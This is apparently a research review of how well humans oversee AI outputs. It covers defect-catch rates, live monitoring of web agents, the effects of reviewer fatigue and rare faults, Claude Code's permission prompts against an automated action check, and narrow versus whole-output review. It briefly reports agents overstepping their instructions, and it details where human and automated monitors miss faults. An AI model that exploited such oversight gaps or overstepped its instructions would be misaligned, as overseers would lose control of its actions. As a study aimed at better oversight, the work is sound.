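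Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks (92% and 91%), but their checks were more often relevant, and they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. It is unclear whether seeing the results caused the improvement, because everyone had also practised with the tool and the type of task by the second round, and no comparison group continued without seeing results. Some participants may also have guessed what the experiment was about. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap", which reviewers have less reason to suspect in ordinary work.

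The overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but they fixed a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable in only 1 of 12. The functions were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail in real software work.

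### Regrading instead of overseeing

Reviewers can also take on too much. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' answers in programming or psychology. They had 82 answers, a model solution and 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's.

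All four groups later described regrading the answers as inefficient. "You still had to read everything," one participant said. Another explained that the layout looked like the exams they used to grade, so they fell back into old habits. The graders could see the AI's marks before making their own judgement, so regrading may have added less information than an independent judgement would. A reviewer who regrades in order will also run out of time and leave the remaining answers unchecked.

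The groups then discussed checking only some answers. They suggested those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and borderline cases where an AI error might fail a student. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. These choices affect which faults a reviewer can find. One participant looked for students the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student". That protects students from unfair fails, but it won't reveal whether the AI marks too generously. Someone who picks easy answers may overestimate the AI's accuracy, because the AI probably makes fewer mistakes on them.

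When the groups designed their own review screens, two left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test so that users would not feel they had to regrade everything. This might well reduce the drift into grading, but the record then no longer distinguishes an answer that someone checked and accepted from one that nobody read. The workshops did not measure how many of the AI's errors each approach caught, so they show how people understood the job but not which method works best.

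### Watching an agent use websites

An overseer who watches an agent live has less control over what to look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate the user, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause, or skip to signal disagreement.

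Participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs. With harmful default settings, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. They avoided it less often for two designs, and always avoided it either way for the other four. But they noticed manipulation slightly less often when overseeing. They said they had seen none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone.

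People could avoid a trick without noticing it because they judged the agent's process instead of the page. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This shortcut would fail against a manipulation that left the agent's behaviour looking normal. Some of the avoidance was also due to the agent, Operator, which the researchers had chosen because it avoided the most manipulation by itself.

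The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants described switching between them and often missing actions, while some followed only the plan. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Participants' attention also narrowed to what the agent had selected on the website. One said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the site that they would have chosen differently. A clearer layout might reduce the switching, but an overseer who follows the agent's path will still tend to miss the options it did not choose.

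### Which traces reveal a shortcut?

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, even when the item they review is small. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are short statements in code about what must be true of a function's result. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the full code. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

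One function in the experiment returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion failed to remove repeats from the first list, so it would reject a correct result. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, although 92% accepted the correct version. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they made 50 judgements of this kind. They got seven wrong out of the 12 in which they relied at least partly on intuition, and four wrong out of the other 38.

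Time on the item is more informative, but it can be misleading. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who missed it took 97. The gap was much larger in Dissanayake and colleagues' "Looks Fine to Me", perhaps because participants there also had to repair what they found. On correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues found that right and wrong answers took about equally long (103 and 108 seconds). A very short time can show that a full check was impossible, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer was confused or had taken a break.

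A manager who ranked reviewers by how busy they looked could easily favour the wrong people. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but the logs are not enough to confirm that. Typing speed and mouse movement did not distinguish good checks from bad ones, and eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not do so reliably.

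The most useful traces show which evidence the reviewer opened and which tests they ran, because these can be compared with the question. Someone who confirms that a source supports a sentence without opening the source has taken a shortcut, however confident they are. Similarly, a test of cancelled charges doesn't check refunds. These traces can prove that a check was too shallow, but not that it was good enough. A reviewer may open a source without understanding it, or run the right test and still reach the wrong verdict, as did five participants in "Looks Fine to Me" who produced evidence of the defect but missed it.

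Reviewers' reports of their own effort are somewhat useful. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful because people use the scale differently. A company could therefore send an item to someone else when a reviewer reports less effort on it than usual. Reviewers would probably stop answering honestly if a low rating counted against them.

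## How does review load change the quality of judgement?

Reviewers take many shortcuts because they have too much to review. Load can lower a reviewer's catch rate by leaving less time for each item, by putting many other items ahead of it, or by making each item larger. When faults are rare, a reviewer who has seen none all day also stops expecting them. This can happen with a short queue too, but long queues often consist mostly of sound items, so heavy load and rare faults tend to occur together.

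### Ten reviewers or five

Suppose the screen in the earlier example flags 585 items every day, of which 90 are faulty. Reviewing all 585 at six minutes each takes 58.5 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day judging items gets through 60, so the company needs ten reviewers. Together they can review 600 items a day, which leaves almost no slack for a busy day. Five reviewers could review only 300 at that pace, so they couldn't spend six minutes on every flagged item.

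| What five reviewers do | Time per item | Items per reviewer | Items left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything in six hours | 3 minutes | 117 | 0 |
| Take six minutes each and stop after six hours | 6 minutes | 60 | 285 |
| Take six minutes each until the queue is empty (11.7 hours) | 6 minutes | 117 | 0 |

Hurrying is not obviously the worst of these. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faults when they have six minutes. If they read 300 items picked at random and leave the rest, they find about 28 of the 90 faults. Reading all 585 at three minutes each finds more than that as long as they still catch at least 31%. So hurrying finds more faults unless halving the time roughly halves the catch rate. That could happen with a check that takes four minutes to set up, such as reproducing a bug. (The company could also shorten the queue by choosing which flags to send, which is a separate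 design question.)

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) has some evidence that the first minutes of a check are the most useful, but its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked AI-written briefs by looking up lines in company accounts. With a single lookup, it caught a third of the planted defects, because it picked the defective line about twice as often as it would have by chance. Extra lookups brought diminishing returns. Human reviewers probably also start with whatever looks most suspicious, but the experiment did not test them.

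The evidence that people miss more faults when they have less time is weaker than it looks. In "Looks Fine to Me", participants who caught a silent defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, but the researchers hadn't assigned those times. Looking for longer may have helped some participants find the defect, but others may have looked for longer because they already suspected something. Participants also told Dissanayake and colleagues that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Haste could plausibly cause misses in this way, but this doesn't show how many faults a three-minute limit would cause reviewers to miss.

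### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment on repeated approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic presents the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) as part of its case for the change.

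Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands as they came up. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic's totals imply this split:

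| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16. The numbers are small, but the commands that the check misses may look harmless to people too.

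Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest. By the fiftieth prompt, testers may be tired, but they have also seen dozens of harmless commands in a row, so they have reason to expect another. The experiment can't separate fatigue from that expectation.

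The 13.6% is hard to apply elsewhere. The testers were working in somebody else's test environment and had nothing of their own at risk if they approved a destructive command. Developers protecting their own company's database might check more carefully, although they might also have clicked through thousands of prompts already. The result also includes no false-alarm rate. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 11% in the experiment.

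Anthropic has an interest in the result because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The earlier post was more cautious and called the automated check "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. A slightly favourable set-up would not explain a gap of 75 points, so it is reasonable to believe that the check beats people who click through prompts. We do not yet know how it compares with someone who has ten prompts a day and time to read them.

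Anthropic also reports that in real use people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users may reject a plan because they found a fault, but also because they prefer another approach, remember a requirement they forgot to mention, or change their mind after seeing the plan written out. Plans also take longer to read than single commands and contain more to disagree with. The contrast does show that the same users reject some proposals, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention to the agent.

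Users' choice of settings is stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Many reviewers shrink their own queue when they can, and the items they stop reviewing are not necessarily the safe ones.

### Vigilance over time

Psychologists have studied fatigue and expectation in largely separate experiments. People detect a smaller share of signals the longer they watch for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. The experiments that showed this used brief signals, so someone whose attention drifted at the wrong moment missed the signal for good. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited applies to this kind of watching.

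Reviewers of separate items can look again after their attention lapses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, and the same is true of a flagged code change. A ten-second lapse causes a miss only if the reviewer gives a verdict without looking again. The half-hour limit is therefore a poor basis for setting the length of their shifts. It applies better to someone watching an agent live, where an action can scroll past unseen.

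Reviewers may still get worse over a long day, reading carelessly or giving up early as they tire. The fall from 17% to 5% in the permission-prompt experiment is consistent with this, but it isn't a classic vigilance decrement because each prompt waited for an answer.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this prevalence effect in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered, luggage-like images for tools. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, then tested it on radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read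 all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even lower rates using millions of trials from a luggage-screening game. The table combines the radiologists' results, the original figures as given in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, and the game's figures from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

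| Who searched | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, luggage-like images | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Players, luggage game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (less than 0.15% of the time) |

The radiologists' result matters most for review, because they were experts doing their real job. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic. But the share of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings, because the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. In the game, the rare items were different objects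 from the common ones, so some may also have been harder to see.

The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of faults and wrongly rejects 16% of sound items. If the same reviewer demanded stronger evidence but was no better or worse at telling good items from bad, they might catch 62% of faults and wrongly reject about 4% of sound items. With 10 faults among 1,000 items, the stricter standard raises the misses from about two to four but cuts the false alarms from 158 to 44. Being strict when faults are rare therefore keeps the total number of mistakes low. Strictness becomes a problem when a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in oversight.

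*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present (Hedges' g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things barely changed (0.13, not statistically significant). Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the effect is less certain. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data.

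The shift was stronger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was there, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. This complicates the earlier argument that feedback helps people learn how far to trust an AI system. It also suggests that the shift is weaker among reviewers than in laboratory experiments, because reviewers seldom learn immediately whether a verdict was right.

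A stricter standard may not fully explain the radiologists' results. If they had only become stricter, the standard model of signal detection predicts that their false-alarm rate would have dropped from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic. It dropped only to 20%, so they may also have looked less thoroughly, or the clinic may have been a harder place to work.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links misses more directly to attention. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After one in four trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The study relies on self-reports and a very dull task, but it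 suggests that rarity and fatigue overlap more than the separate experiments imply, since long runs without a target make attention drift.

Haste also contributes. People answer faster when targets are rare, and in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) many of the misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. However, giving reviewers more time per item may not be enough to help them find rare faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried forcing people to respond more slowly, which did not raise detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift.

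Adding reviewers can also increase the share of cases missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of several students raised the miss rate, and larger groups missed more. If each person is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Majority voting helps when reviewers make different errors, but rarity makes them all more likely to miss the rare cases.

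### Does this apply to AI outputs?

Most of this evidence comes from images. Reading a report or a code change is more like following an argument than spotting a shape, and none of the experiments on AI outputs described so far varied the fault rate to measure its effect on human reviewers. How often reviewers expect faults probably affects their reading too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

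More than half of the items in "Bias in the Loop" and "Looks Fine to Me" were faulty. If the effect does carry over, the same people might miss more faults in ordinary work, where perhaps one change in a hundred has a serious fault. The permission prompts come closer to ordinary conditions, with one bad command in a session that might contain dozens of good ones, and the catch rate there was much lower. But the task was different too, so the lower rate can't be attributed to rarity alone.

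*Counting the Bandages* did vary the fault rate, again with an AI model as the reviewer. A full check took 27 minutes of notional time and a missed fault carried a ten-hour penalty, so checking every line saved time only when more than 4.5% of the briefs contained a fault. When told the true fault rate, the AI reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. A person who follows the same logic will check less as the AI system improves, which is partly sensible. But reviewers usually have to guess the fault rate, and they risk checking too little because the faults they miss make their guess too low.

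A screen should help here, because faults are more common among flagged items. But the 15% fault rate in the running example combines every kind of fault. If most of the 90 faulty items contain wrong figures and one contains a leaked password, reviewers will get plenty of practice at finding wrong figures and almost none at finding passwords. Players of the luggage game also searched for a mix of common and rare items, and they missed nearly three-quarters of the rarest while catching almost all the common ones.

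### Larger changes and longer queues in code review

Software teams already face this load. Before a change enters a shared program, its author submits it as a pull request, and another developer usually reviews it. Coding agents have made such changes easy to write, but someone still has to understand them.

When review time is fixed, the size of a change limits how closely anyone can read it. A reviewer with six minutes for a 400-line change has to read more than one line a second, with no time to open the other files it affects. With three minutes, they have to read more than two lines a second. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites older research showing that the size and spread of a change affect both the reviewer's load and how many defects they find. Research on medical images suggests another reason to expect misses in large items.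 People who find one target in an image often fail to report a second, partly because they stop searching too soon. A reviewer who finds an obvious bug on the first page of a long change may also stop too soon.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They asked how review had changed since AI began helping to write code.

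| What reviewers reported | More than before, or agree | Less than before, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Review is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| "I didn't do as thorough of a review as I wanted" | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

About 9% of the people invited took part, and those with the longest queues may have been the most eager to answer. The question about thoroughness comes closest to measuring quality, but it relies on reviewers' opinions of their own work, and programmers in other experiments were poor judges of whether they had missed something.

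The interviews suggest that each change also takes more effort to review than its size implies. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code quickly and a beginner's code slowly. One said that every change now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code", because nobody knows how much of it the author has read. In the survey, 49% said authors were now unable to explain a change more often, while 26% said less often. Reviews may also take more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

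Developers who had used AI to help with reviewing were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up with their queue, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI for help.

### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined reviewers' behaviour rather than their self-reports. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' changes to open-source projects in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes halved, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

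The typical change did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues instead lean towards habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to agents' code and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

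Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful review, because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. If the agents improved, or their users learned to give them clearer instructions, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. The agents received updates during the period, and the study didn't measure how many faults got through. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 in the later half, but this includes the time a change spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the comments had not become vaguer or less technical. This is weak evidence against habituation, since reviewers who had stopped thinking might well have written worse comments.

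Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the other direction. Over half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings can be true, because more changes may now get a review while each review becomes less demanding. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on what counts as independent review. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code only if those reviews count as independent.

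Evidence from medicine has a similar gap. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies that used questionnaires to measure workload or burnout in a total of 2,885 health professionals. AI that drafts notes from consultations seemed to reduce the load, while AI for reading scans or supporting decisions had mixed effects and sometimes added to it. None used a validated measure of the burden of checking the AI's output, which is the part of the load that matters most for review.

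Reported strain is a good reason to change a job, but it doesn't measure how many errors get through, because an exhausted reviewer can still be careful and a comfortable one can approve everything. To find out how load affects error detection, a company would have to seed errors at random points in the shift, vary the time limit at random, and compare the catch rates.

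## Should a reviewer answer one narrow question or judge the whole output?

A company that can't reduce the number of outputs waiting for review can still change what it asks reviewers about each one. To give a single verdict on a long report, a reviewer has to judge whether the facts are right, whether the reasoning holds, whether anything important is missing, and how much each fault matters. The reviewer has to keep all of this in mind but records only "approve" or "reject".

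The company can narrow the task by having the reviewer judge one sentence instead of the whole report, or by asking a more specific question, such as whether the report gives financial advice rather than whether it is harmful. Either change gives the reviewer less to keep in mind and helps whoever fixes the report find the sentence or rule that failed. Answers also become easier to compare, because two people who reject the same citation probably have the same fault in mind, which may not be true of two people who call a whole report "poor".

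A reviewer who answers one narrow question can miss faults that aren't in any single passage, such as an omitted safety warning or a contradiction between two sections that each look fine alone. A list of questions also covers only the faults that its writer thought of.

### Higher agreement on smaller units

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), raters agreed more when they judged conversations against specific rules than against a general one. The researchers were training Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and wrote 23 short rules for it, such as not offering financial advice. For each harm rule, two raters independently judged the same conversations. Two raters also judged them against a general rule against making harmful statements. The researchers then combined the answers on the specific rules into a single judgment of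 whether Sparrow had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.53 for the combined judgment and 0.37 for the general rule.

Specific rules also directed people's attention. Participants who tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule succeeded more often than those who had only the general rule to target, even though the general instructions listed the specific rules as examples. But the general rule was useful too, because at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted it contained harms that no specific rule covered.

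*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of giving reviewers less text to judge at a time. Reviewers checked whether 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers were faithful to their sources. In one version, three reviewers rated each summary as a whole. In the other, three reviewers answered yes or no for each clause, and the summary's score was the share of yeses. Judging clause by clause reduced the typical spread between reviewers' scores from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 on the story summaries, and from about 12 to between 7 and 9 on the biomedical ones.

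Part of this improvement comes from averaging many answers, which cancels out individual mistakes. If a reviewer misjudged one clause in ten at random, a score based on 20 clauses would have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or 6.7 points. Reviewers' scores can therefore agree as closely as they did for the stories even when a tenth of the answers are wrong.

To measure accuracy directly, Krishna and colleagues also altered 50 clauses in the same work, for example by changing a name or adding a negation, and left 50 others alone. Reviewers judged 93% of the clauses correctly. That is a good result, although changed names and negations are the kind of fault that reviewers should find most easily when checking clause by clause.

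### Six physicians and 300 medical answers

Reviewing small units works well for checking faithfulness to a source. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also works for other questions. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six other physicians judged the 300 answers in two groups of three, so each answer had three judges.

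Every physician rated the same answers in both ways at different points in the study. In the whole-answer version, they rated each answer's correctness, relevance to the question, and communication of risks. In the sentence version, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences on the same three criteria, with each sentence highlighted within the full answer. The table shows their agreement on Randolph's kappa, where 0 is the level expected from random ratings.

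| Question | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Reviewing one sentence at a time helped with judging correctness, where the reviewer compares a statement with medical knowledge, but hurt with judging relevance, which depends on the rest of the answer. For example, one patient asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's answer ended with a sentence about antifungal drugs. One reviewer might reject that sentence because the patient hadn't asked about treatment, while another might accept it because the patient will want to know about treatment next, even though both could call the whole answer relevant.

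The researchers also combined each answer's sentence ratings into a single verdict. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. Agreement on correctness and relevance barely changed (0.88 and 0.29), but agreement on risks dropped to 0.27, about as low as when physicians rated whole answers. To judge whether an answer omits a risk, a physician has to decide which risks it should have mentioned, and neither version provided a list. Bologna and colleagues suggest that future studies try risk checklists.

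Sentence-level review took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for whole-answer review. The physicians found sentence-level review harder and more mentally demanding, but they also felt more successful and less frustrated. They were equally confident with both methods. When they re-rated six answers at the end of the study, they repeated their earlier correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. This conflicts with the main result, but six answers are too few to be conclusive.

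Most of the extra time was unnecessary for rating the answers. Scores based on three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores based on six, and reviewing three sentences took about as long as whole-answer review. Krishna and colleagues also found that judging half the clauses gave a similar ranking of summaries, though the spread between reviewers rose by 30% to 40%.

This saving is useful for estimating how good the answers are on average, but not for stopping the bad ones. If one of six sentences is wrong, checking three at random halves the chance of catching it, however careful the reviewer is. Companies want summaries with very few errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may fail on those.

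The two versions also ranked the answers differently. On a correctness scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 and GPT-4's scored 0.92 when rated whole, but 0.99 and 0.98 when rated sentence by sentence. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers of whole answers mistook length for quality. That seems likely, but those reviewers may also have fairly marked answers down for leaving something out, which sentence-level ratings of correctness can't capture. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

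### Lawyers' preferences against rubric scores

A legal experiment produced almost the opposite result. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as redrafting a contract clause in a client's favour. For each task, they asked for versions that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. This gave them an intended order to test both methods against.

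Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the results. On some tasks, a lawyer scored three versions with a rubric, an expert-written list of criteria worth points. On others, the lawyer saw three versions in pairs and chose the better one each time.

| Measure | Choosing the better of two | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
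| Single comparisons in line with the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The preferences did better on every measure and took less than half the time. The gap looks much larger in the top row than in the middle one because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 preferences per task. If 17 lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 93% of the time. A company that gets one lawyer's opinion on each document should therefore expect 66.9% accuracy.

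The rubrics did poorly largely because their criteria seldom distinguished between the versions. In about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons, both versions received the same score. Yang and colleagues examined a sample of the rubrics and found that most criteria concerned completeness. The versions may well have covered the same issues but differed in how well they handled them. If so, the lawyers applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria measured the wrong things.

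Length also complicates the comparison. The version meant to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, the researchers kept 300 "excellent" versions and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Lawyers then chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

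A simple model splits the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q. The share was 50 + Q + L before the rewrite and 50 + Q − L afterwards. L is therefore 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. This isn't necessarily bias, because a longer legal analysis may contain more useful material, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker versions. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-quality version only 56% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with up to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by long documents, but they may also have read less closely.

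The experiment also varied both the scope of the question and the type of judgment. With the rubric, reviewers gave absolute scores on parts of the document, while for the preference they compared two whole versions. People may be better at comparing than at scoring, whatever the scope of the question. Separating these effects would take two more groups, one comparing versions on a single criterion and one scoring each whole document.

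A smaller study comes closer to separating them. In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) had 15 annotators choose between pairs of AI answers to 20 queries. One group only chose. Before choosing, a second group rated each answer against a general five-point quality specification, and a third answered four to eight specific questions per query about whether the answers were accurate and grounded in the documents. Agreement beyond chance was 0.04 in the first group, 0.32 in the second and 0.52 in the third. All three groups compared pairs of answers, so the difference must come from what they did before choosing.

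The study suggests that narrow questions and comparison can work together. Annotators who had answered the specific questions chose the response that passed more of them 89% of the time. But the study was small, and the company behind it had built an AI evaluator on the same principle. It also measured only agreement, and people who answer the same questions will tend to reach the same verdict whether or not it is right.

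In most review, however, the reviewer usually has one output and must decide whether to let it through, which a preference between two outputs can't settle. A lawyer can correctly prefer one contract clause to another even when both would lose the client's case. Comparison is useful when an AI system has produced several drafts and someone must pick one, but someone still has to check whether the chosen draft is good enough.

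### Agreement is not accuracy

Much of the evidence for narrow questions is data on how often reviewers agree, which is easy to collect because nobody needs to know the right answer. But reviewers also agree when they make the same mistake, and they agree easily when nearly everything they review is correct. The physicians in the medical experiment rated almost all the sentences correct, and two physicians who had approved every sentence without reading it would have agreed perfectly.

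Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of statistic as on the reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two expert scientists judging comments from peer reviews of scientific papers agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa for these judgments is 0.28, which counts as fair, but Gwet's AC1, another common measure, is 0.82, which counts as almost perfect. The two measures estimate chance agreement differently. If each expert called 90% of comments correct at random, they would agree 82% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is low when actual agreement is only slightly higher than that.

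Agreement between reviewers also depends on what one compares. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked the errors in AI-written text. They agreed closely on the total number of errors for each AI system (0.90), but not on exactly which words were wrong (0.37). The totals would be enough to pick the best system but are less help to someone correcting the text, so the claim that narrow review locates errors needs checking in each case.

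A question can be narrow and still unclear. Five annotators in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) rated 30 outputs on a criterion called "Scope Adherence". One marked a single output as below target and another marked 13, mainly because they read the criterion differently. A short trial with a few reviewers would expose a problem like this before it spoiled the results, since low agreement would show that the question needs rewriting.

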